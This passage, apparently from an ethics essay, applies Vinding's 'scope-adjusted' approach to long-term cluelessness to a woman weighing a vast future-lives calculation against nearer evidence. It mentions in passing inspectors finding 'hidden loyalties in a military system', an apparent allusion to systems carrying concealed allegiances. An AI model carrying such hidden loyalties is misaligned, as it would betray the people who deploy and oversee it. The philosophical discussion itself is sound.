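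In *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding considers what to do if we know nothing about the long-term consequences of our actions. He suggests giving weight to several views, including "scope-adjusted" ones, which focus on effects within a range we can reasonably assess. The woman could use this approach to avoid basing her decision entirely on a calculation about 10<sup>16</sup> lives, without treating those lives as worthless. She would give more weight to effects she has some evidence about, such as whether a delay gives inspectors time to find hidden loyalties in a military system, and less to a remote chance she can barely assess. She would still have to use her judgement to set the weights, and people who agree about the asymmetry could choose very different ones.
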